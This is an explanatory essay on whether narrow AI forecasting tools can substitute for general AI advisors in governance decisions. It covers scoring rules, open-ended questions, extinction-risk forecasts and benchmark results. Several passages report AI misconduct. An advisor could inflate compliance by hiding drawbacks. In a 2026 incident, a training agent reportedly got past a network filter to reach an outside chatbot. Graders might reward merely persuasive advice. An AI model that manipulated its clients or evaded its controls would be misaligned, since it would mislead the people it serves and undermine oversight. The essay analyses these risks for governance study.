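# Are AI governance questions too open-ended for narrow forecasting and analysis tools?

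## The dispute over narrow tools and general AI advisors

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. The people who set them must judge what AI systems will soon be able to do, how companies and rival states would react to a rule, and how much risk to accept. Some researchers hope that specialised AI tools can help by forecasting events, working through scenarios and sifting public evidence. Critics reply that such tools suit well-defined questions, but that the highest-stakes decisions are rarely well defined and only a general AI system, acting as a strategic advisor, could help with them.

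### One decision, two kinds of help

A government might, for example, be deciding whether to require approval before the largest AI training runs, the long computations in which models learn from data. Lawmakers in the United States have already drafted related bills. A 2025 Senate bill counted a system as "advanced" if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which LegisLetter, in *S. 2938*, describes as a very high threshold aimed at frontier models, the most capable of their time. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed pausing all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has settled its rules and its process for reviewing models.

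Press accounts of that bill differ on when a company would need approval. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), reports that approval would come before a company deploys a system. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes permits that a laboratory would need to work on "advanced" AI at all, and the head of the new department could move that threshold as the technology advances. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that November, but the form of any law remains open, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), adds that divided government also makes the scope and timing uncertain.

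Suppose an official puts the matter to a forecasting tool. Forethought, a research group, sketches such a tool in *Design sketches* (2026): it takes a question in ordinary language, works out several precise versions, attaches a probability to each, and explains how the precise versions may differ from what the user had in mind. For the approval rule, the official might get back a percentage beside each of these:

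- Will Congress enact a law by 31 December 2027 that requires federal approval before any training run above 10²⁶ operations?
- If Congress enacts such a law, will a developer challenge it in federal court within twelve months?
- If Congress enacts such a law, will a company based outside the United States hold the top score on a named benchmark two years later?

All three questions are resolvable, meaning each has stated criteria and a date by which anyone can determine the answer. Those that begin with "if" call for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if another event happens.

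Forethought also sketches two companion tools. One would simulate the approval rule hundreds of times, with AI systems playing the companies and agencies involved, and report how often each main outcome occurred and which moments decided it. The other would read the public record and describe what a company's position suggests about its incentives.

A general advisor would treat the official's question differently because it isn't limited to predicting whether events will happen by a given date. It might answer that requiring approval before training is the wrong approach and that the government should consider blocking releases instead. The AI company Anthropic has pitched a draft bill of this kind to lawmakers, CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the bill, a federal judge could suspend a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of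 more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then go to court.

A permit rule applies to every training run above a certain size, before anyone knows what the model can do, while the Anthropic draft requires evidence about a particular model first. To choose between them, the advisor would have to consider how quickly courts act, how many skilled evaluators the government can hire, what rival countries would do in the meantime, and which harm the government most wants to prevent. It would then recommend a measure, perhaps one the official had not thought to ask about.

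A narrow tool is an AI system built for one kind of analytic output, such as probabilities for stated events, scenario runs or summaries of public evidence. A general AI advisor is a system that people ask to judge a whole situation and recommend what to do, across fields and without a fixed question format. These terms describe the system's job, so a tool can be narrow even if it is built on the same broad language model as a general advisor.

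### How a forecast earns a score

Narrow forecasting tools have the advantage that anyone can score their forecasts once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A tool that put a 70% probability on a court challenge within twelve months would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if a developer sued and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if nobody did. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, which is a useful reference point.

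The score also rewards honest reporting. A forecaster who believes an event has probability q but reports p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q. So someone who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.21, while someone who believes 70% but reports 90% to sound decisive expects 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better.

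A forecaster often reaches a figure like the 70% by starting with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. For the court challenge, that could be the share of earlier federal licensing rules that companies took to court within a year. The forecaster then adjusts for whatever is unusual about this rule and these companies. Forethought concedes that base rates help least on some of the most important questions, and the dispute over narrow tools starts with roughly those questions. The question "Should we require approval before training?" has no outcome that anyone can code as 0 or 1, so a recommendation to block releases instead can't be given a Brier score.

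### Why anyone wants narrow tools to suffice

The wish for narrow tools comes partly from a wider argument about what sort of AI to build. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants humanity to close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose, and to build powerful, trustworthy tools instead. Its chapter *Engineering the future* sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and capability. Systems with one of these properties worry him least. His examples are a bidding bot for auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and the Go-playing program AlphaGo (capable). Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and would take major efforts to manage. Aguirre would keep the gates closed to systems that have all three in full.

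Aguirre's main argument is that people would give up little by using narrow tools instead of general AI. Biologists and physicists with strong tools could do much of what an artificial scientist would do, though he grants that cures for diseases would take longer. He also argues that waiting, unlike rushing, is reversible. If general AI has some enormous benefit that tools cannot match, people can still build it later, once they know how to do so safely. He wants people to stay at the centre of what a system does and to make the key decisions themselves.

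In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that a large collection of task-focused AI services, including services that develop new services, could do all the work that people imagine a single general agent doing, so no one would need to build the agent to get the benefits. He expects people to stay in charge of high-level strategy, because strategic choices allow more time than tactical ones and because a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. The system would list the costs, benefits and risks of each option, and a person would choose.

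Both proposals need a source of strategic help. Aguirre's plan calls for caps on computing power, limits on what developers may release to the public, and mechanisms on chips. Each is a governance decision at least as awkward as the approval rule. If narrow tools and competent officials can handle such decisions, the plan can do without general advisors. If they can't, its supporters have to allow a general, highly capable system to get advice on keeping out more dangerous ones. That system would have two of Aguirre's three properties, and he warns that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous.

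Neither Aguirre nor Drexler rules out general AI advisors. Aguirre's tools include general "oracles", which answer questions without acting in the world, and Drexler's AI services include superhuman strategic advice. An oracle that advises a government on training runs is a general AI advisor, even if its designers call it a tool. So a person can favour tools over agents and still believe that narrow tools are not enough.

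### The objection as an argument

Two more terms help to state the objection exactly. An open-ended question lacks at least one of these: agreed criteria for a right answer, comparable past cases, a fixed list of options. Integration means combining separate findings, forecasts and values into one decision. The argument then runs:

1. The decisive questions in AI governance are open-ended.
2. Narrow tools answer only well-specified questions.
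3. Nobody can turn the open-ended questions into well-specified ones without losing what matters.
4. People cannot supply the missing integration well enor fast enough.
5. General AI advisors could supply it, and people could rely on them.

Therefore, narrow tools cannot replace general AI advisors.

The word "decisive" in premise 1 limits the claim. Even if a ministry asked a thousand resolvable questions a year and got good answers to all of them, the objection would stand as long as the few choices that determine the outcome were open-ended. The argument also does not imply that narrow tools are useless. Someone who accepts every premise could still want the official to have forecasts on lawsuits and foreign competitors, perhaps for the general advisor to use.

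Premises 1 and 2 describe a mismatch between the questions governments need to ask and those the tools can answer. Premises 3 and 4 each rule out one of the two obvious ways to handle it. The first is decomposition, which means replacing an open-ended question with several resolvable questions whose answers bear on it. In the approval case, the tool could estimate how long a permit would delay a new model and how likely a competitor abroad would be to catch up. Premise 3 is compatible with the tool making these estimates. Its claim is that decomposition leaves out something important, such as whether a given reduction in risk justifies a six-month delay, or whether permits were the right idea.

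Alternatively, officials could combine the narrow tools' outputs themselves, as they do now with reports from economists, lawyers and engineers. According to premise 4, this won't work, for two separate reasons. People might combine the outputs badly however long they have, or they might do it well but finish too late. Forethought partly shares the second worry, warning that AI progress may become hard for humans to keep up with. The two reasons need different evidence, since a study in which experts deliberate for months would provide evidence about quality but little about speed.

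The argument needs premise 5 to get from "narrow tools fall short" to "general advisors are needed". A reader who accepts the first four premises but rejects the fifth is left with hard questions, inadequate tools and no better help. The complaint that narrow tools cannot replace general advisors would then be odd, since there would be no adequate advisor to replace.

The fifth premise also claims both that a general advisor would be competent at integration and that it would reliably use that ability for the people it advises, including where they cannot check the result. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates these two claims in discussing how to hand strategic decisions to AI systems under severe time pressure. The capabilities it lists as necessary include good strategic judgment in very uncertain fields where feedback is poor.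 Its alignment requirement is that the systems faithfully pursue people's interests on large, open-ended tasks whose results people cannot effectively check. Deferring to an AI system, meaning acting on its judgment without being able to check it, requires both competence and reliability.

An advisor can be skilled but untrustworthy, or trustworthy but unskilled. Drexler describes how the first could happen. Suppose a developer trains an advisor to bring about good results. Let p be the chance that the client follows the advice, V the value of the outcome if the client does, and W the value if the client does not. The expected value is pV + (1 − p)W. The advisor can raise it by finding better advice, which increases V, or, when V is above W, by making the client more likely to comply, which increases p. If V is 10 and W is 0, an advisor whose client complies half the time achieves an expected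 value of 5. By playing down the drawbacks, it could raise compliance to 90% and the expected value to 9 without improving the advice. Greater skill at persuasion makes the distortion worse. Drexler proposes judging the advice only by V, the expected value if the client follows it, so that p no longer counts and the advisor gains nothing by manipulating anyone.

The opposite failure can occur without bad incentives. An advisor could report its reasoning honestly and disclose every drawback it knew of, but still misjudge the approval rule because it had little experience of how such rules turn out. An official could confirm that the advisor was sincere throughout and still adopt a bad policy on its advice.

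## What makes a governance question open-ended

According to premise 1, the decisive questions in AI governance are open-ended. The premise is easy to satisfy, since a question counts as open-ended if it has no agreed criteria, no comparable past cases or no fixed list of options. Neither "Should the new regulator hire forty inspectors or sixty?" nor "How much control should people keep over AI?" has an agreed criterion, so both count as open-ended, but a forecasting tool could help much more with the first.

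People also often call a governance question open-ended when it spans several fields, when nobody will see how the rejected option would have turned out, or when the people deciding have different values. Each of the six features can occur without the others, and each causes different problems for a narrow tool.

### Six features that people run together

A question has no criterion for a right answer when people who disagree about it cannot name in advance an observation that would settle it. This feature is central to Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk about getting help from experts or machines whose work the client can't easily judge. Winning a game of Go is a closed task because anyone can count the territory, while designing a great board game is open-ended because the designer first has to work out what makes a game great. Ought's examples also include a governance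 question, which is what risks come with deploying a particular AI system. An official could instead ask whether the system will score above 80% on a stated test of hacking skill. That question has a criterion, but a low score would not prove the system safe to deploy.

Waiting for results may not help either. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, gives the example of choosing which causes to fund. The results can take ten years to arrive, and someone still has to interpret them.

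A question has no comparable past cases if no earlier events came about in a similar enough way for their frequency to guide an estimate. There are many precedents for a company suing over a licensing rule, but none for people losing control of an AI system far more capable than themselves. Many questions fall between these two, and analysts can disagree about which past cases are similar enough to count.

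A question depends on several fields if an expert in any one of them could be right about everything in that field and still get the answer wrong. For example, whether export controls on chips will slow a rival country's AI progress depends on engineering, trade and foreign politics. In Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, describes similar questions, which he calls mysteries. Their answers depend on the future interaction of many factors, whereas a puzzle, such as the number of Soviet missiles, has an answer even if nobody has found it yet. Future energy supply is a mystery because geologists can estimate the oil in a field, but the amount that companies pump also depends on prices, economic growth and new discoveries.

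Many of Treverton's mysteries are resolvable, so a forecasting tool could handle them. World oil production in 2030, for example, is a mystery now, but the figure will be published in 2031. Treverton describes doctors as handling mysteries with probabilities, which they revise as test results come in.

A question is missing options when someone could still add a serious alternative. For example, an official who asks whether to require approval before training has left out court orders against particular releases. A question can also be missing explanations. Treverton recalls that US intelligence treated Saddam Hussein's weapons as a puzzle about technical details and got it wrong. A broader inquiry might have considered whether he feared his neighbours more than the United States and was boasting of weapons he did not have.

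The fifth feature is that nobody observes the outcome of the option not taken. The effect of choosing one option over another is the difference between their outcomes, so it can't be observed directly. If a developer withholds a model and no major cyberattack follows, the decision may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. Treverton makes this point about counterterrorism, where a year without attacks could reflect good prevention, luck or an exaggerated threat. Forecasts can also cause this problem. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) points out that a pandemic warning may lead people to change their behaviour, and the final death toll is then not a fair test of the warning.

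Finally, people disagree about values if they would still rank the options differently after agreeing on every probability and consequence. Suppose two officials agree that a permit rule would delay a useful medical model by six months and cut the yearly chance of a severe AI-assisted attack from 2% to 1%. One thinks the delay is worth it and the other doesn't, and a better forecast would not change either official's mind.

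This kind of disagreement is part of what the planning theorists Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, meant by "wicked" problems, as opposed to the "tame" ones that science handles well. They argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity, so policies cannot be meaningfully correct or false. That may be true of the permit rule as a whole, but a wicked problem can have tame parts, such as the length of the delay, which is an empirical question even if its acceptability is not.

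People can still use a Brier score to grade a tool's forecast on a question that has no precedent, spans several fields or came from an incomplete list of options, so they will find out if the forecast was bad. Missing criteria, unseen alternatives and conflicting values are more serious obstacles, because no future event would show that a recommendation was right.

### The case against extinction probabilities

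Whether AI will cause human extinction is perhaps the hardest question for forecasting. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on the probabilities people have offered. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them an explanation, which a probability alone doesn't provide. They therefore examine the ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

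Forecasters usually estimate probabilities from past cases. Insurers predict accidents from the records of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which records they choose, which is accurate enough for insurance. Geopolitical events are harder to predict, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades studying forecasters, maintains that they can still find comparable cases. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro, they could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would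 lose control of it.

A good theory can partly make up for missing cases. To estimate the risk from giant asteroids, scientists extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones. They then use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate the energy needed to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it would match the brain's, but those assumptions are much shakier and don't address loss of control.

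Without cases or theory, forecasters fall back on subjective judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, gives the number of participants as 169, made up of 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Narayanan and Kapoor report these results for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100:

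| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

An AI expert at the high end and a superforecaster at the low end therefore differed by a factor of at least 100, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the written rationales and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. Averaging the answers wouldn't help if most of the forecasters shared the same bias, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they did. They argue that people often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and that people who already think AI doom is likely may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

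A good track record may not show that a forecaster can estimate the risk of AI extinction, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over and mistakes about very rare events barely affect scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster F who always knows an event's true probability, and a forecaster G who does too, but never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. G scores worse only when the true probability p is below 0.01, by an expected (0.01 − p)² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the difference is 0.01³/3, or about 0.0000003. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would need roughly a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, another common rule.

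Those figures are so large partly because F and G forecast different sets of events, so luck outweighs the tiny difference between them. If both answered the same questions, as people in a tournament do, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either rule. No human tournament comes close to that number, so a track record still can't distinguish someone who puts extinction at 1% from someone who puts it at one in a million.

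Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should adopt policies that help whether the risk is large or small. They also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, because they expect restrictions to increase the risk. A commenter on the essay questioned how anyone could be confident that restrictions would raise a risk that is so hard to estimate.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to far fewer questions than premise 1 does. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because forecasters can build up a relevant record on them. Their worry about these forecasts is how the milestones are defined. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and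 computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was too watered down to mean much for policy.

### The reply from forecasting researchers

By then Tetlock had answered a harsher attack on his field, prompted by the COVID-19 pandemic. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo had dismissed the use of tournaments to assess extreme risks as a "masquerade". They were criticizing forecasts of fat-tailed quantities, such as deaths in pandemics and wars, where a few enormous events account for most of the total. Tournament forecasters usually predict whether a quantity will pass some threshold, and those predictions give little information about how far past it the quantity might go.

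In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) calculate the expected deaths from disasters whose death toll exceeds a threshold K. If P is the probability of exceeding K, the expected deaths are K × P plus a second term for the amount by which deaths overshoot K. In the standard model of a fat tail, the probability of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−α), and the second term is K × P/(α − 1). Smaller values of α mean fatter tails.

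Now take two hazards that each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people. K × P is 10,000 for both. If α is 3, the overshoot adds 5,000 expected deaths, and if α is 1.1 it adds 100,000. A perfect forecaster would say "1%" both times, although one hazard is about seven times as bad as the other. At α of 1 or less the second term is infinite, and Taleb and his co-authors put pandemics and wars in that range. (The size of the world's population rules out a literal infinity, but the overshoot can still dwarf the first term.)

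This objection matters more for the thresholds that laws tend to use than for extinction, because no outcome could kill more people than extinction. The draft bill Anthropic proposed would let a judge act on a risk of more than $1 billion in damage. A forecaster could be right about the chance of exceeding that amount without indicating whether the damage would be $2 billion or $2 trillion.

*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) replies that the US intelligence community sponsored the tournaments to improve its analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, not to measure extreme risks. The organisers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the average Brier scores of Tetlock's programme were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market of analysts with access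 to classified information. Some questions were about possible early signs of something worse, such as small naval clashes in the South China Sea.

They also propose a division of labour in which forecasters estimate probabilities and policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept. They illustrate this with hypothetical curves based on tournament data. An alarm that catches half of the real threats would also go off in 16% of the cases without a threat if it relied on superforecasters, and in 31% if it relied on ordinary forecasters. Catching 84% of the threats would raise those false alarm rates to 50% and 67%. Even with the better forecasts, officials would have to choose between catching more threats and having fewer false alarms.

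Their other reply also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. Anyone who recommends precautions against some dangers and not others is relying on probabilities, even if they don't write them down. Without probabilities, a vocal group with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, so they need some way to identify them.

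Taleb and his colleagues ask what practical difference it would make to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. On the other side of the debate, Tetlock and his colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. The examples are compatible, because a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L. If C/L is 5%, raising the estimate from 1% to 10% makes the precaution worth taking, but at 15% it is already worth taking, so refining the estimate to 17% doesn't change the decision.

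The two sides disagree less about the rarest events than their tone suggests. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the gains from their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the gains disappear. They defend forecasts of warning signs and near-term events, and they show that refusing to state a probability doesn't remove the need for one, but their argument doesn't justify a precise probability of AI extinction.

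### Four decisions from 2026

The six features are easier to assess in real decisions. The table applies them to four decisions from 2026, and several of its entries are debatable.

| Feature | OpenAI pauses training | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | White House accord | Evaluators inside laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion for a right answer | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
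| No comparable past cases | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Depends on several fields | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Options not yet listed | No | Partly | No | No |
| Rejected option never observed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Disagreement about values | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

In September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's AI agents had probed US government websites. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. What the agents did and whether a repaired filter now blocks the same route are both checkable facts.

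The decision to resume training is more open-ended. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it would restart once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, but that condition does not specify a test. The company could add one by having testers try to get an agent past the controls. If 3,000 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, at least for attempts of that kind. Someone would still have to decide whether 0.1% was low enough.

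Anthropic's decision in February was open-ended in more ways. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anyone can compare the old policy with the new one, and a benchmark could show which company was ahead on a given date. But the case for the change depends on what competitors would have done if Anthropic had stopped. They might have slowed down too, or taken its customers and carried on with weaker safeguards, and nobody will find out which because Anthropic gave up the pledge. Even people who agreed about the competitors could disagree about whether a company should do something it considers dangerous because others will do it anyway.

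The White House accord of 29 September had more precedents. President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A forecaster could estimate whether each company will appoint an auditor by starting from the record of voluntary codes in other industries, and the result can be checked. Whether the government should have sought a binding law instead is a different kind of question, because the answer depends partly on how much power people want the state to have over companies. Also, all six companies joined the accord, so no one will see how they would have behaved under a law passed at the same time.

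The proposal for embedded evaluators was the least open-ended of the four. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the idea and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Other industries have similar arrangements. The US nuclear regulator stations resident inspectors at power plants, and bank examiners work inside the largest American banks. Researchers could count the serious faults that evaluators find and the company's own staff missed. If some laboratories admit evaluators and others refuse, or they start at different times, comparing them would give some evidence about the option each did not take. The laboratories would still have to decide how much commercial secrecy to give up, and researchers could not settle that by counting faults.

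### Which features are common

None of the four decisions was entirely a matter of checkable fact, so premise 1 is true in a weak sense. It is less convincing as a claim that these questions are completely open-ended, because each had parts that a narrow tool could address and that would have mattered to the people deciding.

The two most common features are that the question depends on several fields and that nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to. Disagreement about values is nearly as common. A lack of comparable cases is less common than talk of unprecedented technology suggests, because it applies more to the feared catastrophes than to the measures considered against them. Nobody has lost control of a superhuman AI system, but governments have long experience with inspectors, audits and voluntary codes. That experience can help a forecaster predict whether a measure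 will work as planned. It is much less useful for estimating how far the measure reduces the chance of catastrophe, and there Narayanan and Kapoor's objection remains strong.

Missing options also look rare, but four well-known decisions are weak evidence of that. Once a decision is public, people compare the options that somebody thought of, so a better one that nobody raised goes unnoticed. Missing options could be more common than the table suggests, and a general advisor might have a real advantage where they occur.

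A general advisor's advantage over a narrow tool is harder to see when outcomes are unseen or values conflict. A general advisor could not observe what would have happened if Anthropic had kept its pledge, and giving officials better information would not make them want the same things. Premise 1 therefore holds as the claim that decisive questions usually contain a part with no checkable answer. On that part, a general advisor would often have no more to check its answer against than a narrow tool would.

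## What forecasting and analysis tools can answer

Premise 2, that narrow tools answer only well-specified questions, is false if taken literally. Tools such as Metaculus's Autocast will give a number for almost any question about the future. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes using it with Metaculus's director of product to ask about a war between the United States and China, and about whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. It is harder to know which numbers deserve trust, and that depends on how a system produces them and whether anyone can check them.

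### From a question to a probability

Most AI forecasters combine a general language model with a "scaffold", a program that takes the model through a series of research steps. Suppose an official asks one of these forecasters whether a developer would challenge the approval rule in court within twelve months.

The system first has to fix the wording, including whether a lawsuit by a trade association counts and whether the twelve months start when the president signs the law or when the rule takes effect. The forecasting company FutureSearch has automated this kind of work, which Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. AI agents read a news article or company document and propose rough questions, and another agent adds exact criteria. The agents need to search the web even at this stage, because without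 it they tended to write plausible questions that were already out of date, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when its organisers had moved it to 2026. More agents then check each question for quality, ambiguity and whether another agent will be able to look up the answer. FutureSearch generated 14,073 draft questions from 2,500 texts and kept 1,499 after filtering and removing duplicates.

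Next, the system searches for evidence. GreeneiBot2, which won a spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, runs several news and web searches in parallel and takes screenshots of the pages that will settle the question, according to its developer's description published by Metaculus. Machines can also check sources that few people would bother with. Robert de Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

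The system then looks for a base rate, such as 12 lawsuits over 20 comparable licensing rules, and adjusts it. Metaculus gives its own bots simpler instructions. For yes-or-no questions, it tells the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world changes slowly most of the time.

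Many systems repeat this process, often with different models, and combine the estimates. Suppose two runs put the chance that the developer sues at 60% and 80%. If it sues, the runs' Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while a combined forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't, the runs' scores average 0.50 and the combined forecast scores 0.49. The combined forecast is better by 0.01 either way, because the Brier score squares errors, which gives large ones extra weight.

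Combining forecasts works less well when some of the forecasters are bad. In the spring tournament, Metaculus compared bots with a team of professional forecasters. The best bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points per question, and teams of the best two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse than the small teams.

Finally, someone has to find out what happened and score the forecast. FutureSearch's automated agents had trouble doing this for events that the press would not have covered. When asked whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, the agents found no reports that it had and gave the wrong answer, because they needed to search the list itself. An expert who checked 100 of the automated resolutions found four errors, and needed 13 minutes per question on average, even with help from AI. Some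 governance questions would be hard to resolve for the same reason, such as whether a regulator quietly granted a company an exemption.

### Why outcomes are useful for training

Once a question resolves, developers can score the forecast without relying on anyone's opinion of the answer. They can train a model to get better scores, or change the scaffold and see whether the scores improve. They can also give a system only the information available before a past event, collect its forecast, then change the instructions and run it again with no memory of the first attempt. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that this is impossible with human forecasters.

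Tests on past events can mislead, because a model may have learned about the period in training. In one such test, FutureSearch found no sign that Claude Opus 5 had learned the outcomes this way. But its training ended closer to the test dates than some rivals' training did, so it covered more of the recent news and may have helped the model search more precisely. FutureSearch could not rule out that this improved the model's results.

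A single outcome also reveals very little about a forecaster's skill. Suppose independent events each have a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's expected Brier score is only 0.01 lower per question, so they need roughly 230 questions to have a 95% chance of being ahead. An automated system can answer that many in an afternoon and be scored on them within months.

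A government will decide only once or a few times whether to require approval before training, and it won't see what the other choice would have led to. To train an advisor on such decisions, developers would need people or other AI systems to grade its advice. The advisor would learn to give advice that the graders like, which is not always the advice that works. Drexler's worry about advisors that gain when people follow their advice applies here too, since a grader who can't check the advice may reward whatever is most persuasive.

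### How well the forecasts do

FutureSearch generated its 1,499 questions in late September and early October 2025. They concerned events up to 31 December, and the company resolved them in January 2026. One model gathered the evidence for each question and a model then turned it into a probability. Bosse and colleagues report these scores for three of the combinations they tried:

| Forecasting model | Brier score | 95% confidence interval | Calibration error | Refinement |
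|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.123–0.146 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.141–0.157 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.168–0.191 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

About 29% of the questions resolved "yes". A forecaster who knew this in advance and answered 29% for every question would have scored 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro's score was about 35% better.

The last two columns split the Brier score into calibration error and refinement; the score equals calibration error minus refinement plus 0.207. Calibration error measures how far a system's probabilities are from the frequencies of the events, so it is low if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Refinement measures how well the system separates events that happen from events that don't. Most of the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from refinement, so the stronger model was mainly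 better at telling which events were likely. Bosse and colleagues improved the stronger model's score a little more by having it consider subquestions.

Much of the subject matter would be useful to a government. Regulation and policy made up 22.5% of the questions, US government and public policy another 12.6%, and court cases and investigations 10%. One question asked whether a British sentencing bill would become law by the end of the year. Others were about trade, wars, hurricanes and sport. But none of the twelve topics was AI. Bosse and colleagues leave question sets on AI development to future work, along with questions of the form "If policy X is enacted, will outcome Y occur?", which they consider especially valuable for decisions.

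The test also never required the systems to forecast more than about ten weeks ahead, because FutureSearch gathered its evidence in late October. Large institutions rarely do much in that time, and those that had announced a plan almost never acted within three months. A tool that accounts for this could keep an official from expecting a new rule too early, but it would be much less help in predicting what the rule will do over ten years.

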